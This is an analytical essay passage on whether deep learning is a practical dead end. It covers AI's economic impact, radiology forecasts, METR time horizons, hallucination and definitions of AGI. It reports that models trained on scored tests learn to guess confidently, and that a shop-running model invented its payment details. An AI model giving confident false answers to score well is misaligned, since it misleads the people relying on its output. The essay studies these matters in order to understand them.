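This estimate reflects the value people placed on tools they already had, so that value would remain if progress stopped, at least until the models' knowledge got too old. It's less clear how fast it would keep growing. Stanford HAI thinks broader and deeper capabilities plausibly drove the increase, in which case some of the growth depended on improvements that would stop. Better models may also have driven the rise in large firms' use during 2026, though a freeze would remove a common reason for waiting, which is that next year's model might make this year's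 project obsolete.

### "Not yet paying its way"

Critics can accept all this and still object that the benefits are small. In November 2026, a panel of twelve experts chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge published the third report of AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every five years. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel found that AI's economic impact did not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way."

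The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, similarly called adoption of generative AI "shallow". Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* quotes its finding that in most of the countries it covers, 60% to 75% of adults use the technology at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it daily for work.

The evidence on the labour market is more mixed, and Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the AI100 report, describes it as contested. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises some of the studies the panel used. In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed work. Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in exposed jobs but no extra unemployment, and researchers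 found no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. A 19% gap would be a large effect if AI caused it, but we could infer little from it about whether the firms involved were getting more done.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has come close to calculating the economic gains if models stopped improving. He started from the kinds of task that the models of 2024 were meant to perform, and the Richmond Fed quotes his conclusion that it is "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from them. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* puts his estimate at about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity over a decade. Brynjolfsson expects much more. Acemoglu's figure is probably too low for a freeze that began in late 2026, because his inputs are now two years old and newer models can do a good deal that the 2024 models could not.

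But if he is right, 0.7% of a roughly $31 trillion American economy is about $220 billion a year by the end of the decade. A macroeconomist could fairly call that small, since it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. For people who build and sell software, it would mean many worthwhile projects. Much of the disagreement over whether the benefits are "thin" is about whether to compare them with the whole economy or with individual software projects.

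### The forty-year wait for the electric motor

The usual reply to the objection is that important technologies always look disappointing at this stage. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made this case when people were asking why computers had not raised productivity. Electric power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. By 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and the big gains in productivity came only in the 1920s.

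Electric motors worked well enough in 1900, but factories were still laid out for steam. A single large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine, so machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor and changing nothing else, which saved some fuel but little more. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build on one floor instead of several, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, engineers who could design them, and workers trained to run them. Owners also had to be willing to scrap old equipment that still worked.

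A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged process is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old belts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the lesson of factory electrification to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and spreading those products through the economy. They argue that products can spread no faster than people, organisations and institutions change, however quickly the methods improve. If they are right, it would be a long time before a halt in model development affected most users.

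The reply gives a reason why benefits might be late, but no evidence that they are coming. A technology that will transform the economy in 2045 and one that never will may look the same in 2026. People also remember the electric motor precisely because it succeeded. Motors improved and electricity got cheaper while factories were adapting, so the example doesn't clearly show what happens when a technology stops improving.

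The wait may be shorter this time. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, because it runs on devices people already own. But reorganising a hospital or an insurer around it may still be slow, since reorganisation is what took the factories decades.

If delay is the right explanation, firms that have reorganised their work should start to pull ahead of similar firms that haven't. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. If they again report no effect in 2029, the comparison with electric motors would be much less convincing.

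### Radiologists since 2016

Enough time has passed to check one prominent forecast about medical imaging. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Demand for radiologists grew instead. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year. Hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses AI heavily in imaging, employed 55% more radiologists than at the time of the forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis.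 He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Mousa counted more than 700 AI models that the American regulator had cleared for radiology. Most do one narrow task, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a doctor looks at that scan first. A hospital needs many such models to cover what one radiologist sees in a week, and a model that did well in testing may do worse on another hospital's scanners. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, overseeing scans and teaching. Doctors also tend to order more scans when reading them becomes quicker.

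Hinton predicted what networks would be able to do and assumed how hospitals would respond. His prediction was partly right for some kinds of scan, but his assumption about hospitals was wrong, and that mattered more to anyone choosing a career. A medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have stayed out of a field that later had a shortage, while a company selling software for sorting urgent scans could have found customers throughout. The slow uptake supports the third premise. It also supports the explanation that some of the software wasn't good enough, and we can't use employment figures to distinguish between the two.

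### Who loses if progress stops

If models stopped improving, practitioners and the investors who fund the models would be affected differently. A practitioner pays for each use and can stop at any time. If the model saves more than it costs, the practitioner gains even if no better model follows. Investors have put money into data centres years in advance, and many did so expecting models to keep improving.

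According to Windfall Trust, the five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. A recent economics paper forecasts that this will reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, and treats the spending as a sign that the companies expect a productivity boom. If models stopped improving and Acemoglu's estimate proved right, American gains of $220 billion a year would look small compared with that spending, even though the equipment lasts for several years and also serves customers abroad.

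The companies wouldn't get most of those gains. The AI Index cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators have captured only about 3% of what their technologies were worth to society. The rest goes mostly to the people who use them. At that rate, the innovators' share of $220 billion would be less than $7 billion a year. Frontier companies' revenue had already passed that figure by early 2026, but much of that revenue is not profit because the companies have to buy a lot of computing to earn it. It may therefore be fair to say that the investment is "not yet paying its way", but that judgment may be a poor guide for an accounts department deciding whether to buy the technology.

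Some people in the AI industry think it is in a bubble. When the newsletter Newcomer polled the audience at its AI summit, 80% of respondents said so, though they were almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's coming share offering.

A crash would affect practitioners too. The OECD warned that AI companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another, so slow returns could cause defaults that spread to banks. In its bad scenario, a market crash combined with high energy prices would lower global growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027. Customers would cut their software budgets, and a supplier that had been selling below cost might raise its prices or close. In the delegation example, a price rise, like extra minutes of checking, would make tasks with a narrow margin no longer worth delegating.

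Data centres, however, would still exist after their owners went bankrupt, and whoever bought them cheaply could run the existing models for less. Buyers acquired much of the fibre-optic cable laid during the dot-com boom this way. Practitioners can also reduce the risk by building on open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep using after the developer fails, provided they have access to computers that can run them.

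## Whether unreliability limits practical use

A cheap and permanent supply of models is worth little to a practitioner who can't trust what they produce. Of all the reasons to call deep learning a dead end for practical purposes, unreliability is probably the best. The argument has four premises:

1. A model has some chance of making a mistake at every step of a task.
2. Mistakes accumulate, so longer tasks are more likely to go wrong.
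3. Many jobs need near-certainty.
4. Scaling does not remove the mistakes.

If all of this is true, deep learning can't do long tasks that have to be done correctly, however much developers spend on it. It could still do short tasks and work where a few mistakes do no harm.

### How quickly mistakes add up

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such tasks, the model would have to average no more than about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

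If automatic tests catch nine mistakes in ten and the model repairs them, the rate of mistakes that survive falls from 1% per step to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. This is an objection to the premise that mistakes accumulate. The premise that every step carries some risk still stands, because the model makes mistakes as often as before.

| Steps in the task | Success with no repairs | Success if nine mistakes in ten are repaired |
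| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Repairs at this rate let the model attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. At 1,000 steps the original problem returns, and only better checks or a better model would help.

The calculation also assumes that the checks find the kind of mistake the model makes. If a model misunderstands what a program is for and then writes its own tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding. The model also has to fix the mistakes that the checks find. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team led from Princeton gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had reviewed their own drafts and found many of the problems that the human reviewers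 later raised, but they responded mostly by adding caveats. They also dropped their most ambitious goals on the first day and never really changed course afterwards.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the agents failed because they lacked the judgment to act on criticism they already had, not because of one chance error in a long series of steps. Calculating the odds of independent mistakes doesn't account for this kind of failure.

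### METR's time horizon and Ord's half-life

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates this time for each task in a collection, runs an agent on the tasks, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's chance of success at each length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. The 80% horizon is shorter because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks. Both horizons refer to human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

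How much shorter should the 80% horizon be? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found that METR's data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. For an agent with half-life *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

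success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

In Ord's model, an AI agent has a 25% chance of completing a task that is two half-lives long. For an 80% chance, the task length is *t* = 0.32 × *h*, where *h* is the half-life, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. One rationale Ord gives is that a task is a series of steps, and failing any of them can end the attempt. His model therefore roughly expresses the first two premises of the argument as an equation.

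The half-life model doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's original suite of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The mismatch is smaller for GPT-5. *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, where the half-life model predicts 44 minutes.

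Both models failed at short tasks more often than their long-task results would suggest. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in kind. If a fifth of the tasks at every length require something an agent can't do, its success rate can't exceed 80%, even on tasks that take a person one minute. Adding up a small risk of failure for each minute of a task doesn't account for this limit.

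Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton with showing in early 2026 that a Weibull curve fits better. It adds one number, *k*, to the equation:

success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model again. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate per minute declines as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. For an agent with the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.5, the two versions give:

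| Chance of success | Longest task at a constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Longest task at a declining failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 80% | 1 hour 33 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 10% | 16 hours | 36 hours |

The declining rate helps people who can tolerate many failed attempts at a very long task, but makes things worse for those who need a 99% success rate. Even 44 minutes is well above the 27 minutes that METR measured. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower *k*, nearer the human value of about 0.37, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. Ord says this puzzles him, and he suspects that the data for any single model are noisy.

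The 15-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right at such high success rates. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly objects that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses a 50% horizon to predict which jobs AI can take over.

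The same analysis supports the premise that scaling doesn't eliminate mistakes, but not if that means their rate is fixed. According to Ord, *k* has barely changed over the years, while newer models fail less often at every task length. Their horizons have grown by about the same factor at every success rate. But with *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, and it would have to double about ten times to reach the present 50% horizon.

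Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and less from scaling the model itself. That matters for his case against scaling, but less to a practitioner, who can buy the model and the harness together.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

METR's tasks need clear conditions for success, which a lot of work lacks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use agents. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

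Naam extrapolated the nine- and six-hour figures from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, using a rule of thumb that about five points double the 80% horizon. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The highest actual METR result on Naam's chart is 4 hours at 80% success, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because it uses an older model from one company and newer models from another, but it suggests that a good part of the factor of 33 depends on the extrapolation.

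OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September post, reports that agents completed a larger share of tasks on their own in October than in March. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These two October figures allow a rough check on Naam. If the tasks in the two groups take about three hours and six hours, a constant failure rate would turn 46% success at three hours into 21% at six. OpenAI's 35% is much higher, so the failure rate also seems to decline over the course of real tasks. A Weibull curve through both points reaches 80% success at about ten minutes, close enough to make Naam's 16 minutes believable. But if both success rates were five percentage points higher, the curve would reach 80% at 15 minutes. Because the curve is so flat, small errors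 in judging success change the 80% horizon a lot.

Such errors are likely. OpenAI says in the September post that it used an AI agent to classify whether each task succeeded and measured difficulty by estimated human working time. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true success rate was lower if those were mostly failures. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. Naam made an adjustment in the agents' favour because researchers sometimes give them ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break.

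Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may also reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The improvement could instead be understated if people who trust their agents more give them harder work.

The METR and OpenAI task times may also describe different kinds of people. METR's task lengths are based on a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the field can be faster by an estimated factor of up to ten. If OpenAI's times describe people who know its code well, a METR task of ten hours could correspond to an OpenAI task of one hour. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would shrink Naam's ratios from 33 and 41 to about three and four. He is right that the gaps are larger than tenfold, but the remaining difference might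 be modest.

The quantities are therefore too different for dividing a benchmark horizon by 33 to give a usable figure. The direction of the gap is more convincing. Google's figures point the same way, though they cover only one period. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on its new model, also finds that humans remain involved even where parts of AI research are becoming automated.

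People who accept the gap still disagree about whether it will close. Todd reports in *the most important graph in ai right* that when METR's researchers rated their tasks for "messiness", agents did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate. On this view, performance on real work lags the benchmark. However, none of the rated tasks was as messy as original research, and Naam says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from changing tasks can't settle whether the gap will close. In an earlier essay, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Naam allowed that he could be wrong and asked for better data. Kinniment and colleagues at METR also find that measurement is getting harder.

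OpenAI's staff make heavy use of agents that fail more than half of their longer tasks, and figures on this use may be the most informative evidence for practitioners. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, staff gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The staff are judging their own company's product and don't pay for their usage. Even so, few people would use a tool this heavily if its failures cancelled out its successes.

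### Confident false statements

Some failures are hard to notice because the output looks just like a correct answer. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for false output that is worded confidently, such as a made-up court case, dosage or programming library function.

Newer models don't always hallucinate less. In April 2025 OpenAI tested three of its reasoning models with questions about public figures. The older o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions, compared with 33% for its successor o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 tended to make more claims overall, both right and wrong.

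Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offered a broader explanation later that year in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argued that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, then a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will therefore tend to get models that guess when they don't know the answer. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

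OpenAI illustrated this with results from a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model knew slightly less but gave about a third as many wrong answers. Google's models changed in a similar way. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. That rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to about 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi reviewed the documents for the autumn 2026 model of that name and found that hallucinations were down again, though Google still lists them as a limitation.

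These tests use questions that are hard to answer from memory, so hallucination rates are much higher than in ordinary use, especially where the model can look things up. But the results show that developers can reduce hallucination a good deal without a much more knowledgeable model. Developers haven't eliminated it, and a model that declines half the questions is safer but less useful.

Hallucinations do more damage when the model can act on them. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a model run a small shop for its employees. The model sometimes made up the address of its payment account, so it couldn't receive customers' money. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

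### Which uses can tolerate the errors

Whether a practitioner can use an unreliable model often depends less on how frequently it fails than on how much harm the failures do and how easily people notice them. The missing payments at Anthropic's shop, for example, were annoying but easy to notice.

| Errors are | Examples | How practitioners can use the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to detect | Code with good tests, extracting figures that must add up to a known total | Let it try, check automatically and retry |
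| Costly to detect | Research, legal analysis, the design of a large program | Use it for drafts and for parts that an expert can check separately |
| Irreversible | Sending money, deleting records, giving medicine | Let it prepare the action, with approval by a person or by well-tested software |

A use in the first row can be practical even with a low success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Even a 25% success rate can be useful if a person can recognise the failures within a few minutes, as in the delegation example.

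Uses in the second row are riskier. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appeared to have completed could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. The Princeton-led team spent over a hundred hours reading its agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong. People under pressure may be tempted to skip checks that take that long.

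Whether a model that makes mistakes is still worth using depends on how much harm an unnoticed mistake does. Suppose a firm saves 40 minutes each time it gives a task to a model, and 2% of the results contain a mistake that nobody catches. On average there is one such mistake for every 50 tasks, which together save about 33 hours. If the mistake takes less than 33 hours to put right, the firm still gains. A misfiled expense claim takes far less time than that to correct, but no amount of time saved on the other tasks would make up for a mistake that caused a bridge to collapse.

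The premise that many jobs need near-certainty is most convincing here, but people aren't nearly certain to succeed either. In Hamilton's analysis, an agent would do better on very short tasks than a person with the same 50% horizon. Hospitals and banks handle human error with second signatures, checklists and limits on what one employee can do. They can apply the same procedures to a model if those procedures will catch its mistakes.

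Google does something like this when it uses Gemini 4 Argon to translate old code into the newer programming language Rust, including the kernel, or core, of its Fuchsia operating system, which has more than 800,000 lines. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google puts such rewrites through automatic and manual audits, emulation tests and verification before using them. A mistake in a kernel could do serious harm on a customer's device, but Google can still find and correct it before release. The audits delay that irreversible step without making the model more reliable, and Google has to subtract their cost from what the model saves.

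Other work leaves no time for an audit. A self-driving car, for example, can't wait for approval before it brakes. The book excerpt *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* points out that autonomous vehicles and customer-service agents still need some human help, and that the practical difference between automating 99.9% of a process and all of it can be vast. A company that receives 10,000 customer enquiries a day and handles 99.9% of them correctly still gets ten wrong. It may need far fewer employees than before, but it still needs some, and it has to find those ten enquiries among the 10,000.

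## What counts as the general intelligence that was expected

Software that answers 99.9% of a company's enquiries correctly might count as generally intelligent by one definition and not come close by another. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, points out that current systems meet some people's definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and fall well short of others'. She thinks the term stopped being useful in 2022, when the first ChatGPT was clearly general in a way that earlier AI had not been, but was still below human level in most ways.

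People used the term "artificial general intelligence" differently from the start. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term from 2001, meant machines that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. A machine that could plan a factory's work but not do any of it might meet Legg and Goertzel's definition, but probably not Gubrud's.

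### Four definitions and the models of late 2026

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, rate an AI system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Above the lowest level, they compare it with adults who have the relevant skill:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
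- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI". No system had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level they thought best matched many older ideas of AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places systems from around 2024 still at the Emerging level.

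A model that matches the median skilled adult on 75 of a test's 100 tasks is a Competent AGI if "most" tasks means a simple majority, but not if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues expected the right figure to be very high but declined to set one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later DeepMind paper, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. So we can't say with any confidence whether the latest models are Competent.

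*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI models against the standard of a well-educated adult, using human psychological tests adapted to cover ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in storing long-term memories. But a total score can hide an important gap. If the ten areas counted equally, a model with full marks in nine and none in long-term memory would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember the previous day's work.

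Chollet thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, after allowing for its priors (what it has built in), its experience (what it has practised on) and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. By this definition, if two systems have the same priors and the same amount of practice on tasks that nobody specified in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

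Chollet wants to exclude skill that developers get just by supplying more data. A program could store millions of game situations with a good move for each, then look up the closest match. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would learn almost nothing that helped it with a different one. He also treats generality as a matter of degree, so his definition has no natural threshold. The closest thing to one is learning as efficiently as people do, over the same range of tasks.

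It isn't obvious how to score a language model this way. A model might read ten pages about a new programming language and then write working programs in it. If only the ten pages count as experience, it learned about as efficiently as a good programmer, but if pretraining on much of the internet also counts, it needed far more material than any person could read. Models' scores on the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to test learning efficiency, have risen sharply, and people disagree about how much of the rise reflects it.

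The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that is strict enough to forecast. AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, compared with human performance in 2025, and at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes the bar as "the top human performance", which would be harder still.)

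The price limit is fairly generous. If a lawyer's time costs $100 an hour, the system may cost $500 for each hour's worth of work, which would buy 12.5 million output tokens from Fable 5.2. The ability condition is harder to meet, because a system that fails in even one occupation doesn't meet the definition.

The most ambitious definition comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't assume that the machine has a body, a personality or feelings, as machines in fiction often do.

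Good's reasoning makes continued improvement plausible but doesn't establish how fast it would be. Suppose the first doubling in ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that such growth in natural systems typically reaches limits long before that and levels off in an S-shaped curve. They don't know where the limits would be for AI that automates AI research, a process that "has only just begun".

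| Definition | Do Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra meet it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent AGI | Disputed | No agreed pass mark (Morris and colleagues) and no adequate test (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*) |
| Human-like efficiency at learning new skills | Disputed | High skill doesn't settle the matter when training data is so plentiful (*On the Measure of Intelligence*) |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | No | In Hong's trial of both models at Epoch, neither met its standard for an employee |
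| Good's self-improving machine | No | The automation of AI research has barely started (Genewein and colleagues) |

The two "no" answers describe current models. They don't show that deep learning is a dead end, because a method can fall short of a goal for years and still reach it. Critics also need to show that deep learning can't reach general intelligence, and their argument would have to be different for each definition. For example, being unable to learn on the job might rule out general intelligence under Chollet's definition but be only a minor shortcoming under Morris's.

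### Robots, cars and house cats

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning professor at New York University, said that AI had passed an everyday notion of AGI. LeCun, who also teaches there, replied by citing robots, cars and house cats.

Wilson's claim is reasonable if general intelligence is taken in the everyday sense of a computer that can hold a conversation on any subject and help with most kinds of writing, coding and analysis. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that the best language models were AGIs, because they handled so many topics, tasks and languages and could learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues objected that a model must also perform these tasks well, so one that can do maths but is not reliably correct doesn't qualify yet. This objection has weakened as models have improved, but OpenAI's agents still failed on more than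 half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026.

LeCun's robot examples matter if general intelligence includes physical work, as it did for Gubrud. They don't directly show that deep learning falls short of the definitions used by Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute, which leave out physical tasks.

Driving is better evidence about learning efficiency than about skill. A teenager can learn to drive with tens of hours of practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep learning model to learn driving from examples alone. Driverless cars have improved since that paper appeared in 2019, but even a perfect one wouldn't meet Chollet's objection if it had needed millions of times more practice than a person.

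The house cat is the oddest comparison, because a cat fails all four definitions. It can find its way around an unfamiliar home and judge a jump, but it can't draft a contract. The comparison shows that machines lack an ability some animals have, but not that general intelligence requires it.

Office work might also turn out to require an understanding of the physical world. LeCun thinks a system can't plan well unless it can predict what its actions will do, and Morris and colleagues allow that physical experience may be necessary for some cognitive tasks. If it is, AI should hit a limit on desk jobs, and we can test this by watching how well it does them. If it isn't, Wilson and LeCun could both be right, because Wilson was talking about the range of things models can do and LeCun about things they can't.

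### Who moves the bar

Each side in this dispute accuses the other of changing the definition. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the usual complaint about sceptics, that they change it every time AI improves.

Chess is the classic case. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many people assumed a machine would need these abilities to play it well. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, and researchers concluded that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* explains that people use general abilities to play chess, but a machine can take shortcuts that are useless for anything else.

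I think the researchers were right to drop the test, but they only found out it was a bad one after a machine had passed it. A sceptic could reject every new test the same way, so a standard set in advance is more informative.

In 2022 Marcus set a test for general intelligence with five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Models have come closest on the proofs. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They also mention that AI converted Bun, a 500,000-line piece of software, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Bun is 50 times as long as the program Marcus asked for,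 but the AI had an existing program to work from, and software of that size almost certainly contains bugs. Whether a model "understands" a novel depends on who asks the questions. Of the five tasks, models look furthest from being able to cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

So people can deny that AI has met this standard without changing the standard. Marcus hasn't changed his definition of AGI either. He defines it as a general, flexible intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" a person's. He repeats the definition in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* and dates it to May 2023, although Morris and colleagues cite it from 2022.

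Marcus sometimes asks for more than his definition requires. Legg, now at Google DeepMind, has said that some people want to set the bar so high that most humans would fail. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus compares Legg's position to lowering a basketball rim from 10 feet to 7. He says people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but we expect a calculator to be right every time. That is a good standard for a calculator, but it is well beyond "comparable to" human reliability, so Legg is right on this point. It makes little difference in practice, since a harness can give the model a calculator.

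Others have set a higher standard. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, some of them drawn from law and economics. He also gives five predictions and says what would refute each.

Critics accuse enthusiasts of weakening the definition of general intelligence until existing products meet it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues could claim success only by redefining what AGI has historically meant. He says the term originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, rather than high scores on a fixed set of tasks.

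History supports only part of this complaint. Legg and Goertzel were already talking about cognitive tasks in 2001, so leaving out robots doesn't lower the bar. Calling a system AGI because of its breadth, however often it makes mistakes, does lower it.

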